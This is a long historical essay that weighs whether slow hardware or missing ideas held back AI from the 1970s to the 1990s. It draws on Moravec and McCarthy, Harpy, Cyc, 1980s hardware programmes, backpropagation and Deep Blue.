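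The computer's side of this comparison is more certain than the brain's, but the 160 seconds may still be several times too long. Ten seconds at about a million instructions per second allows roughly 150 instructions per pixel, whereas a program that keeps running totals can update a local average with a handful of additions and subtractions. For the brain, Moravec assumed that the whole visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, whose neurons researchers understood much better.

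He checked the result with a second estimate, based on how many different states a system could reach in a given time. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and each able to change once per millisecond:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PDP-10:}&\quad \frac{(5+4+18)\ \text{bits}}{10^{-6}\ \text{s}} = 2.7\times 10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}\\
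\text{Brain:}&\quad \frac{40\times 10^{9}\ \text{bits}}{10^{-3}\ \text{s}} = 4\times 10^{13}\ \text{bits per second}
\end{aligned}$$

The ratio is about 1.5 million. Moravec's correction for instructions that give the same result in any order cut the PDP-10's figure to 8.5 million bits per second, which raises the ratio to 4.7 million.

I don't think the agreement between the two estimates adds much.

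Both assume that the brain uses its neurons efficiently, and the second counts the variety of a system's states whether or not they do anything useful, so a machine that produced random numbers would score well on it. Moravec also calculated that a processor might reach a trillion bits per second if engineers could rewire its 100,000 components for each task. Time-sharing and a slow programming language, however, could leave one user with 10,000 bits per second. The brain's rate was 40 times the first figure and four billion times the second, so the size of the gap depended on what one counted as the computer.

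Moravec thought that the gap could close in about ten years. In 1976, $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10, if the buyer ordered in quantity, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million such machines, enough for human equivalence. By his own later figures, AI researchers in the late 1980s were paying about $10,000 for a workstation of about 1 MIPS, so a million dollars bought about a hundred. (The workstations had screens and far more memory, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair.)

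Moravec also needed a way for so many processors to exchange messages, so he adapted a sorting network designed by K. E. Batcher. The network's cost per processor grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. Going from a thousand processors to a million doubles the logarithm, so the cost per processor rises only fourfold. This was a design on paper, and it left open how to divide an AI program into a million parts.

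### Flight and brute force

A gap in computing power does not by itself show that more power would produce intelligence. Moravec supported this further claim with an analogy to flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but people found it extremely hard to achieve with heavy, weak engines. He wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and that designers can best refine the aerodynamics after some experience with bad aeroplanes.

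The history of flight only partly supports the analogy. The Wright brothers needed a light engine, but Samuel Langley had a better one. In 1903 his full-sized aircraft, with an engine of about 50 horsepower, crashed into the Potomac River twice. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, after years of work on gliders and how to control them.

Moravec claimed more directly that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which the machines of the day were too slow to run. Researchers therefore spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. He considered this honourable science but a slow way to get the job done.

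He also explained how faster machines could produce better ideas. Researchers could try competing schemes that were too slow to run in 1976, and the results would often suggest improvements. They could also save time by writing programs in ways that were easier but made them run more slowly. A program in interpreted Lisp, the main AI programming language, took less effort to write than good machine code but ran 10 to 100 times slower. This part of the argument assumes only that researchers had more ideas worth testing than machine time to test them, which is a weaker assumption than the brute-force claim.

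### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, which is in a file dated 29 May 1976. He doubted that a billion-fold increase in power would be enough, although Moravec considered only a million-fold increase necessary. He thought that existing computers, if well programmed, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision", but he granted that the million-fold increase might be part of the shortest path. The "perhaps" suggests that he was less sure about vision, the task on which Moravec had based his first estimate.

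Several of McCarthy's comments were about biology. Moravec had argued that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, because it had evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and squid. McCarthy understood Moravec to be arguing for neural networks because animals have them, and objected that evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. He acknowledged that Moravec might only have been comparing nerves with hormones, which does seem to be what the passage was about. He also remarked that organisms had apparently remained very simple for most of the two billion years of evolution. If anything, this helps Moravec's case, because it suggests that the later steps towards intelligence were comparatively quick.

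McCarthy shared the essay's general optimism but called the sentence about known brute-force solutions "simply false". He used Moravec's own numbers to propose a test. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, for one complete picture. The KL-10, a newer model of the PDP-10, would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should be able to demonstrate it. McCarthy also thought that the reduction from 1.6 million to 100,000, a factor of 16, allowed too little for operations that a program could skip.

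### One picture and a million pictures

This was a fair test of Moravec's claim. A finished program that took nine hours to interpret a photograph would have been useless in a robot, but it would have shown that only speed was missing. Memory would have been tight, since a million pixels at eight bits each nearly fill the 262,144 words of a typical PDP-10, but a patient programmer could have processed the picture one strip at a time.

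Moravec did not have the program. He could name some useful operations, such as edge detection, but nobody knew all thousand or how to turn their results into a description of a scene. McCarthy was right that a known solution would not have had to wait for a faster computer.

Finding an unknown solution, however, takes many trials. The times below are calculated from McCarthy's two figures and assume that one person has the whole machine day and night.

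| Task | PDP-10 (older KA model) | KL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | 44 hours | 9 hours |
| One minute of human vision, at ten images a second | 3 years | 7 months |
| 100 trial programs, each tested on 100 pictures | 51 years | 10 years |
| One pass through a million pictures | 5,100 years | 1,000 years |

The third row matters most for a researcher in 1976. It covers only a hundred attempts at an unsolved problem, and only a hundred test pictures for a program that may have to cope with different objects, lighting and angles. Even with sole use of a KL-10, a researcher who began this work in 1976 would not have finished until 1986.

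The last row concerns programs that learn their operations from examples. This approach eventually worked well for recognising objects, using about a million labelled photographs, and training requires many passes through them. A researcher in the 1970s could have used smaller pictures. At 256 × 256 pixels, one pass on the KL-10 would take 63 years instead of 1,000, and using fewer operations would reduce the time further. Even so, a method that runs slowly can be practical for processing one picture but not for learning from a million. Faster hardware alone would not have been enough, because researchers had not yet taken up backpropagation and nobody had a million labelled digital photographs.

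### The machines that AI researchers did not use

Moravec did not accept the correction. He repeated the brute-force sentence word for word in a 1978 version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He did soften a claim that McCarthy had disputed, writing that human beings were "perhaps" rather than "probably" not the most intelligent animals individually.

Moravec also tried to explain why his colleagues paid so little attention to computing power. He wrote that early researchers had often worried that their machines were too small, but the field had since "swept under the rug" the possibility that these machines were vastly inadequate. He blamed wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done, and the fear that funders would decide AI was impractical. That fear was reasonable after the Lighthill report, but it does not explain McCarthy's opinion very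 well, since he expressed the same view in comments on a student's essay, where he had no funder to reassure.

One consequence, according to Moravec, was that AI researchers used weaker machines than they had to. The largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the original PDP-10. They cost around $10 million, compared with about half a million for a PDP-10 when it was new, so they offered roughly five times as much speed per dollar. But DEC had designed the PDP-10 for time-sharing and unusual programming languages, which gave AI researchers good reasons to prefer it.

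Chess was an exception. Moravec reported that in March 1977 a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open against players in the two classes below master. The program ran on a Control Data machine about 20 times as fast as earlier chess computers. In his review of Lighthill, McCarthy had expected that master-level chess would probably have to wait until programmers could easily give their programs general patterns of position. The Northwestern program came close to that level mainly by searching more positions. Its programmers had also improved the software, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the faster machine.

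### Harpy

Speech recognition provided a better comparison, because one laboratory built several programs for similar tasks. In 1971 a group led by Allen Newell recommended a five-year American research programme with unusually exact goals. A program had to understand connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences. It could use about 300 million instructions per second of speech, which would take a 1-MIPS machine five minutes. The group's specification assumed a 100-MIPS machine, much faster than those AI laboratories had.

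In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy described the series of programs that he and his colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon. The first, Hearsay-I, combined separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, and followed whichever interpretation looked best so far. It got 69 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Its successor, Dragon, represented all permitted sentences as paths through one network and searched every path in parallel. Dragon had a simpler design and ran five to ten times slower, but it reduced the error rate to 51 percent.

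Harpy, which the group demonstrated in 1976, kept Dragon's network but not its exhaustive search. Bruce Lowerre, whose thesis was *The Harpy speech recognition system*, based the design on measurements of how the various choices in Hearsay-I and Dragon affected their performance. Before Harpy could recognize speech, another program took 13 hours on a KL-10 to combine the vocabulary, grammar and pronunciations into a network of 15,000 nodes. Harpy then divided each sentence into short segments of sound. At each segment it extended all the surviving paths through the network, scored how well they matched the sound, and dropped those that scored well below the best, a method called beam search. It typically had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes, and it never had to go back to an earlier choice.

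With a vocabulary of 1,011 words, Harpy got 3 percent of words wrong and misunderstood 5 percent of sentences. It used roughly 30 million instructions for each second of speech, about a tenth of the computing the planners had allowed. The group's more elaborate program, Hearsay-II, had independent modules that posted their guesses to a shared data structure and responded to each other's. With the same vocabulary and grammar, it misunderstood 16 percent of sentences and ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

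Moravec could fairly have cited Harpy as a wide, simple search that beat a cleverer design. But Harpy also did less computing than its rival, because its designers had found a better way to organise the search and had done much of the work in advance. Beam search was the kind of algorithmic progress McCarthy wanted, and the PDP-10 was good enough for this task once somebody had found the right program.

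The result also bears on Lighthill, who had called large expenditure on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". He thought that programs could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was very small, such as the ten digits. Harpy recognised 1,011 words, but its grammar allowed, on average, only about 17 different words to follow any given word. With 17 choices for each word after the first, the number of possible five-word sequences falls from about 10^15 to roughly 84 million. Detailed knowledge of a narrow subject had limited the combinatorial explosion, much as Lighthill said it would have to.

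Reddy blamed the field's slow progress on the number of ways to design a speech recogniser. A designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which Reddy estimated gave between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The decisions affected one another, so the group had to test them in complete programs, and it built several of these to throw away. Dragon needed up to 50 million instructions to process each second of speech, so testing it on 162 sentences of about two seconds each could take four and a half hours on a 1-MIPS machine. A faster computer would have let the group compare more designs in five years, as Moravec argued, even though its final design did not need one.

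### McCarthy's position in 2007

McCarthy held to his view for the next three decades. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) acknowledged that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. Ordinary computers had become thousands of times faster, but he thought those of 30 years earlier (machines of about 1977, such as the KL-10) "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

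McCarthy argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers do not understand the mechanisms required to do the task efficiently. He applied this to chess programs, which made up for their limited mechanisms with enormous searches, and he blamed the poor play of Go programs on the same lack of understanding.

This principle makes his position very hard to test. If a program succeeds through heavy computation, McCarthy can count it as a sign of ignorance, however useful the program is. If no efficient program appears, he can answer that nobody has found one yet. In the same article, McCarthy predicted that researchers would eventually build a "child machine" that learns from reading and experience. He did not estimate how long it would take to teach such a machine on a 1977 computer.

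## The 1980s: new machines, expert knowledge and backpropagation

In the 1980s companies began to buy AI, mostly expert systems. These programs apply a specialist's knowledge to one narrow kind of problem, such as diagnosing blood infections or checking that a computer order includes all the necessary parts. Many of the people who built them thought AI was held back by a lack of knowledge. Meanwhile the Japanese and American governments spent heavily on faster machines for AI, which partly tested the opposing view that hardware was the bottleneck.

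### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system keeps its knowledge, usually if-then rules, separate from the "inference engine" that chains the rules together. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped to build DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill thought worked best. Feigenbaum concluded that such programs owed their performance to their knowledge, and that a fairly simple inference engine would do. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) listed acquiring, representing and using knowledge as the important technical issues. He came to see acquiring knowledge as the field's critical bottleneck.

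To acquire the knowledge, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran them on test cases, showed the specialist the mistakes and repeated the process. Specialists often could not explain how they reached a judgement, as Samuel had found with checkers players. MYCIN, a Stanford program for blood infections, had only about 500 rules. A 1-MIPS machine could work through them while a doctor waited, but writing them took years. On the view that knowledge was the bottleneck, a faster computer would have added almost nothing.

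Expert systems were also brittle, failing badly just outside their subject. McCarthy pointed out in 1983 that MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline for cholera, although the patient would die long before the course ended. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the "unrealistic expectations" of the time with the results of actual projects. Even Feigenbaum (1993), in *Tiger in a Cage*, claimed only that expert systems had partly realised the pioneers' dream, in narrow areas.

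### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that a shortage of common-sense knowledge caused both problems. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down that knowledge by hand, at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, formed by American companies. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) illustrated the gap with two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To make the same inference, a program needs to know that people react only to events they are aware of, and that news of famous people reaches their old enemies.

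Lenat expected a large store of such knowledge to make further knowledge easier to add. Someone entering an article on Britannia metal could copy the existing description of pewter and change the details. His group planned to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the common sense their writers took for granted. A team of 10 to 50 people would then enter the remaining 30,000 or so. At one paragraph per person per day, the whole encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years, or five years for 30 people.

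The first articles were slow work. The statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings had six possible meanings, for example that the wings were short in centimetres, or that they were small for the bird's body compared with those of other water birds. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The group guessed that this would fall to one entry per ten articles after the first few thousand.

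Lenat and colleagues had little interest in faster hardware. They wrote that "parallelism is not a panacea" and that it was usually a worse choice than using knowledge to guide the search. They would turn to parallelism if the system became too slow and better guidance did not help. But they also listed Lisp machines, a new kind of computer for AI programmers, among the things that made a project of this size possible.

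In *Cyc*, a critical obituary of the project, Liu put the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and found no evidence of general intelligence. The original figure of 150 person-years covered only the encyclopedia, so it is not quite comparable with the 2,000. Lenat (1995) had expected Cyc to start learning by reading in the mid-1990s. He also recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success". The 1985 article said that the project might fail in some ways, but its detailed timetable suggests more confidence than that. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described Cyc as ready for use. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed combining Cyc's explicit reasoning with language models.

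Cyc's developers had access to vastly faster computers in its later decades, so slow hardware does not explain its failure. That failure is also evidence against the idea that enough handwritten knowledge would let a program learn the rest. Lenat's group had considered machine learning at the start, but decades of work had convinced them that it would not scale up without a large base of knowledge. A shortage of computing power and machine-readable text could also have explained machine learning's disappointing results, and nobody in 1985 had an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming, "as most people in AI did", that people would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. Later language models learned to use words by training on large amounts of text.

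### Four attempts to build better machines

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers for logical reasoning. A year later the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about a billion dollars on it over a decade. Lisp machines and the Connection Machine both came out of MIT's AI laboratory. Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine as a graduate student and then built it at his company, Thinking Machines.

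| Effort | What its designers wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second | About 100 million, on the largest parallel machines |
| Strategic Computing | 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS for a vehicle's vision system | Several parallel computers, including Warp, with about 100 million arithmetic operations per second |
| Lisp machines | A computer that ran large Lisp programs well for one user | That, at roughly 1 MIPS |
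| Connection Machine | A million small processors | 65,536 processors, with a peak of about 1,000 MIPS |

A logical inference is one application of a rule to a fact. The Japanese planners estimated that each took 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so even their lower target meant at least 10,000 MIPS. Existing computers managed tens of thousands of inferences per second. The engineers came close to the lower target, but this did not produce the conversation and translation programs the planners had hoped for. Faster inference did little to offset the combinatorial explosion, and it could not supply the knowledge that Feigenbaum thought was missing.

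DARPA's planners worked backwards from military applications, including a driverless vehicle. The vehicle followed a test road at about 3 km/h in 1985 and briefly reached about 20 km/h in 1987, but its vision programs were unreliable and had trouble with shadows and changes in the light. It did not carry the computers that the planners had in mind. Moravec later estimated that following a road takes about 100 MIPS and finding three-dimensional objects in clutter takes about 10,000. By that estimate, the planners had asked for far more computing power than the road required, though not obviously too much for open country.

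Lisp machines did what their designers intended. Each gave one programmer sole use of a processor, much more memory than a PDP-10 program could normally address, and special circuits that checked the type of each piece of data as the processor worked on it. The market collapsed around 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for less money. Moravec estimated that a specialised design can be ten times as efficient as a general-purpose one. Ordinary computers doubled in performance every 18 months in the 1980s, so they would have cancelled a tenfold advantage in five years. Competition from ordinary computers also hurt the Fifth Generation machines.

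Hillis wanted the Connection Machine to find the right fact in a large memory from a few clues, a problem Good had described in the 1960s. Each concept would have its own small processor, and all the processors would search at once. In the first model, each processor handled one bit at a time and had 4,096 bits of memory, for a total of only 32 megabytes. Nobody had a store of common-sense knowledge worth searching on it, since Lenat's group had only just begun building one. Many customers bought later models for physics and other scientific calculations.

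### Too small, and built for logic

Someone who thinks hardware was the bottleneck could reply that none of these machines was nearly fast enough. In 1998 Moravec estimated the human brain at 100 million MIPS. By the same method he put one retina at 1,000 MIPS, which a full Connection Machine matched at its peak. The Fifth Generation's lower target was about a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain.

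This may be true, but it is about as hard to test as McCarthy's claim, because an advocate could explain away the failure of any computer below 100 million MIPS in the same way.

The better reply is that the programmes mostly paid for machines to run logic, and that learning programs would have made more use of the speed. Two experiments on the machines provide some evidence for this. In 1987 Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg ran NETtalk, a neural network that learned to pronounce English text, on a Connection Machine. It trained several hundred times faster than on a VAX, a common minicomputer. At Carnegie Mellon, Dean Pomerleau used the Warp computer to train ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a van from camera images. These were small demonstrations, but the extra speed was immediately useful. The hardware programmes are evidence against the view that symbolic reasoning mainly needed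 faster machines, but much weaker evidence about whether learning did.

### The one-MIPS plateau

Most AI researchers never used a Connection Machine. Moravec's one-MIPS plateau describes what they did use.

| Period | Typical AI machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
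| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec mainly blamed a shortage of money. Support for military-related research fell after the Vietnam War, and when funding improved in the early 1980s, more research groups shared it. Researchers used the falling price of computing to buy more machines, and then one each. He also blamed habit and a "lingering opinion that the early machines really should have been powerful enough". McCarthy still held that opinion. In *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), a set of written interview answers, he put human-level AI between 5 and 500 years away because there were "conceptual problems not even formulated". He did not mention faster computers among the things it needed.

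The early part of the plateau is not as flat as Moravec describes, since the PDP-6 and PDP-1 were roughly four and ten times slower than the 1-MIPS machines of 1990. Even a tenfold gain is small compared with the hundred-thousand-fold growth he gives for computing in general. The fall in spending per machine, based on his prices, roughly accounts for the difference. If a 1960s machine cost $3 million, spending per machine fell 3,000-fold by 1990, and combining that with a tenfold gain in speed gives a 30,000-fold gain in speed per dollar.

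### Landmark systems and their training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, seem to contradict Moravec. They estimated how many arithmetic operations were needed to train each of 123 landmark machine-learning systems, and found that before 2010 the number doubled roughly every 20 months. Thirty years at that rate is 18 doublings, or about 260,000-fold growth, whereas Moravec reports almost no growth over the same period.

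The growth figure is less certain than it looks, because only 19 of the systems date from before 2010. The more exact estimate of the doubling time is 21.3 months, which gives about 120,000-fold growth over 30 years. The 95 percent range is 17.0 to 29.3 months, which corresponds to growth of about 2.4 million-fold at the fast end and 5,000-fold at the slow end. Even 5,000-fold is far more than Moravec allows.

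Much of the disagreement arises because Moravec's figure is a speed, while Sevilla and colleagues counted the total operations in a training run. A run that lasts a month uses 43,200 times as many operations as one that lasts a minute on the same machine. If the month-long run were on a machine six times as fast, it would use about 260,000 times as many. Nobody has shown that training runs grew by that much, but researchers who had their own workstations could leave them running for longer.

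The two datasets also cover different programs. Sevilla and colleagues included only systems that learned, improved on earlier results and were notable, for example because more than a thousand later papers cited them. This excluded Cyc, MYCIN and most other AI programs of the 1980s. Famous systems are also more likely to have run on unusually good computers. Hanson had asked Moravec whether the typical machine or the best one sets the pace of research. One dataset is closer to describing typical machines and the other the best ones, so they conflict less than they appear to.

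Finally, the 20-month figure is an average over 58 years. The fitted trend rises about seven-billion-fold between 1952 and 2010. Moravec thought that the power available to one AI program doubled every year after 1990. If that had continued until 2010 (his data end in 1998), power would have grown a millionfold, leaving a factor of about 7,000 for the 38 years before 1990. Longer runs and better-equipped laboratories could plausibly explain much of that. So the plateau may well describe ordinary AI programs, but it does not show that nobody could train a larger learning system.

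### Backpropagation

In 1983, the American journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, then a little-known advocate of neural networks. Wright remembers Hinton talking energetically about "massive parallelism", very many simple units working at the same time. Such networks still lacked a good way to train the units between input and output, the problem on which perceptron research had stalled.

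In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a solution in *Nature*. Others had found backpropagation earlier, but this paper and a longer chapter by the same three persuaded many researchers to use it. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so a small change in one connection usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust it. In the 1986 networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get x and outputs 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

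The program first runs an example through the network and compares each output y with its target t. It then works backwards, calculating for every unit a number δ, which measures how much the error would change if that unit's total input rose slightly. For an error of ½(y − t)² at each output:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Output unit:}&\quad \delta_k = (y_k - t_k)\,y_k(1-y_k)\\
\text{Middle unit:}&\quad \delta_j = h_j(1-h_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k\\
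\text{Change in weight:}&\quad \Delta w_{jk} = -\varepsilon\,\delta_k\,h_j
\end{aligned}$$

Here h_j is the output of middle unit j, w_jk is the strength of its connection to output unit k, and ε sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the output is 0.8, the target is 1, the middle unit's output is 0.5 and their connection has strength 2. The output unit's δ is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032. With ε = 1, the connection grows by 0.032 × 0.5 = 0.016. The middle unit's δ is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × −0.032 = −0.016. Because this is negative, the connections that feed the middle unit should change to raise its output too. The program goes through all the examples this way many times.

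Backpropagation saves a great deal of computation. Without it, a program could change each connection slightly in turn, run the example again and see whether the error fell, but a network with 18,000 connections, about the size of NETtalk, would need 18,000 extra runs per example. One backward pass gives the same information for all the connections and takes perhaps as much computation as two forward runs. The saving grows with the size of the network.

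The networks in the *Nature* paper were tiny. One learned to tell whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical, after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. Another, with roughly 600 connections, learned the relationships in two twelve-person families from 100 facts, each presented 1,500 times. At 20 instructions per connection, training the second network would take a 1-MIPS machine about half an hour. If Moravec's plateau is right, a PDP-10 in the early 1970s could have done it almost as quickly, so for these demonstrations, at least, researchers had lacked the idea rather than the hardware.

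Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams noted that backpropagation would be easy to run on parallel hardware, but they did not present it as having to wait for larger computers. They acknowledged that it could settle on a poor solution, but said this rarely happened in practice and that a few extra connections usually helped. Their main reservation was that it was not a plausible account of how brains learn, and they recommended looking for a version that was.

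In a 1989 review of learning methods, Hinton was more worried about size. He estimated that training time on an ordinary computer grew very roughly with the cube of the number of connection strengths to learn, because larger networks take longer to run and need more examples and more adjustments. By that rule, a network ten times the size of the family one would take about three weeks to train on a 1-MIPS machine, and one a hundred times the size would take 57 years. (Yann LeCun's digit-reading network of the same year had fewer strengths to learn because many connections shared one.) With a separate processor for each connection, training time would still grow with the square of that number. Hinton concluded that the next challenge was to make networks learn faster and generalise better, to handle larger and more realistic tasks.

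## From 1990 to 2012: faster machines, larger datasets and graphics processors

Moravec's one-MIPS plateau ended around 1990. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he wrote that the computer power available to research robots had risen from about 1 MIPS to 1,000 MIPS in roughly a decade. The prices laboratories paid for machines had stopped falling, and each new machine was much faster than the last.

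In the 1990s, AI improved quickly in several areas where progress had been slow for years, as it should have if hardware had been the bottleneck. But many researchers were also replacing handwritten rules with statistical learning at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from faster hardware.

### Robots, speech, handwriting and driving

Moravec's field improved in step with its computers. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a robot with a camera, took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. In the early 1990s robots with 10 MIPS computers mapped corridors as they drove, and by 2000 a program running at 1,000 MIPS could build a detailed three-dimensional map of a room. Such a map holds about a thousand times as much information as a flat one, and for years Moravec's group had thought it would take too much computation. In 1992 they found methods that reduced the computation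 a hundredfold. Processors also became about a hundred times faster during the decade, so the new methods contributed about as much to this result as the faster hardware did.

In speech recognition, the change of method came first. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes how, in the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM gave up on encoding linguists' knowledge. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, such as words, and learns from examples how likely each state is to follow another. The examples included 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

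If overnight means ten hours and a sentence lasts five seconds, the system was about 7,000 times too slow. By the end of the 1990s, dictation programs based on the same approach ran on home computers. A large mainframe of 1984 had perhaps 10 to 20 MIPS and a good desktop computer of 1998 had about 500, so faster processors account for a speedup of 25 to 50 times. Much of the remaining speedup must have come from better search methods.

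Speed mattered more for training. Moravec describes Sphinx II, which Reddy's group demonstrated in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. It handled several thousand words from any English speaker and had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers. If it kept up with the speaker, it used only about four times as much computation per second of speech as Harpy had in 1976. But if training required as much computation per second of speech as Harpy used, one pass through 300 hours of recordings would take a 1-MIPS machine just over a year and a 100-MIPS machine less than four days.

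Programs that read printed text changed in a similar way. Moravec reports that the first good ones ran on computers of about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces, and later ones learned everything from examples. He thought a 1-MIPS program had to be carefully handcrafted, whereas a 100-MIPS program had more settings than a programmer could adjust by hand. Neural networks also did well at this task. Researchers at Bell Labs trained them on digits from American envelopes, and from 1996 a commercial machine used their system to read cheques. The early versions date from the late 1980s, so learning worked here before machines became much faster.

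Road-following depended less on learning. In 1995 Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5 steered itself for 98 percent of a 4,600-kilometre trip across the United States, while a person worked the pedals. Its program tried several curvatures for the road ahead and kept the one that best straightened the lines in the camera image. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich had a van reach 96 km/h on an empty motorway, an easier task, with far less than Moravec's 100 MIPS. A handful of small microprocessors was enough because the program predicted where the edges of the road would appear and processed only those parts of the image.

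### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½, and it owed more to speed than any of the other successes did. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second, using 480 chips designed only for chess alongside 30 ordinary processors. Moravec rated its general-purpose power at only about 1,000 MIPS, but the chess chips made it equivalent at chess to a machine 3,000 times as powerful. Few AI projects could justify designing their own chips, and the power available to a typical program in 1997 does little to explain how IBM won.

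Statistical learning played a small part in Deep Blue. Its chips scored each position using about 8,000 features, which the engineers and their grandmaster advisers had mostly chosen by hand. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov by four games to two in 1996. Before the rematch, the team roughly doubled the speed and added about 1,600 features. With thirty moves per position and ideal alpha-beta pruning, doubling the speed extends the search by only about 0.4 of a turn. The added chess knowledge may therefore have mattered at least as much as the added speed in the rematch, although Deep Blue could not have competed with Kasparov without the chips.

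Moravec also used the match to support his estimate of the brain's power. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was about a thirtieth of the 100 million he had calculated for a human brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth, and a hundredth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

### Why neural networks lost favour

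Little of this success came from neural networks. Hinton (2015), in *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, recalled that by the 1990s machine-learning researchers had largely given up on backpropagation because it seemed unable to make good use of several hidden layers (those between input and output). The exceptions were convolutional networks like LeCun's digit reader and a related design for speech.

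One cause was the vanishing gradient, which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in a German thesis in 1991. At every step back through the network, backpropagation multiplies the error signal δ by a connection strength w and by the slope of the unit's output, h(1 − h). Along one path through a network with eight layers of connections, the signal takes seven such steps:

$$\delta_{\text{first}} = \delta_{\text{output}} \times \prod_{l=1}^{7} w_l\,h_l(1-h_l)$$

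The slope is at most 0.25, when h = 0.5. If every connection has strength 1, the signal shrinks to at most 0.25^7 of its original size, or one part in 16,384. The first layer then learns thousands of times more slowly than the last. If the units are nearly fully on, with h = 0.9, the slope is 0.09 and only about one part in 20 million gets through. Larger connection strengths could compensate, but they tend to push units towards 0 or 1, where the slope is even smaller. If the slopes stay high, the signal can instead grow out of control, doubling at every step when the strengths are 8 and the slopes are 0.25.

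A faster computer could have made up for some of this by running longer, but changing the units or the starting strengths would have taken much less computation.

The second cause was small datasets. Bell Labs trained its 1989 digit reader on about 7,300 examples. A large network can memorise that many without learning to recognise new ones, so researchers had little reason to build one.

They also had a good alternative. The support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. If each example x_i has a label y_i of +1 or −1, the program finds the w and b that solve:

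$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the smallest w gives the widest gap. A common version allows some mistakes. The boundary is flat, but the method can also produce curved boundaries by comparing examples through a function called a kernel. For example, squaring w·x has the same effect as adding every product of two pixels as a new feature. A 16 × 16 picture has 32,896 of these features, but the computer doesn't have to store them.

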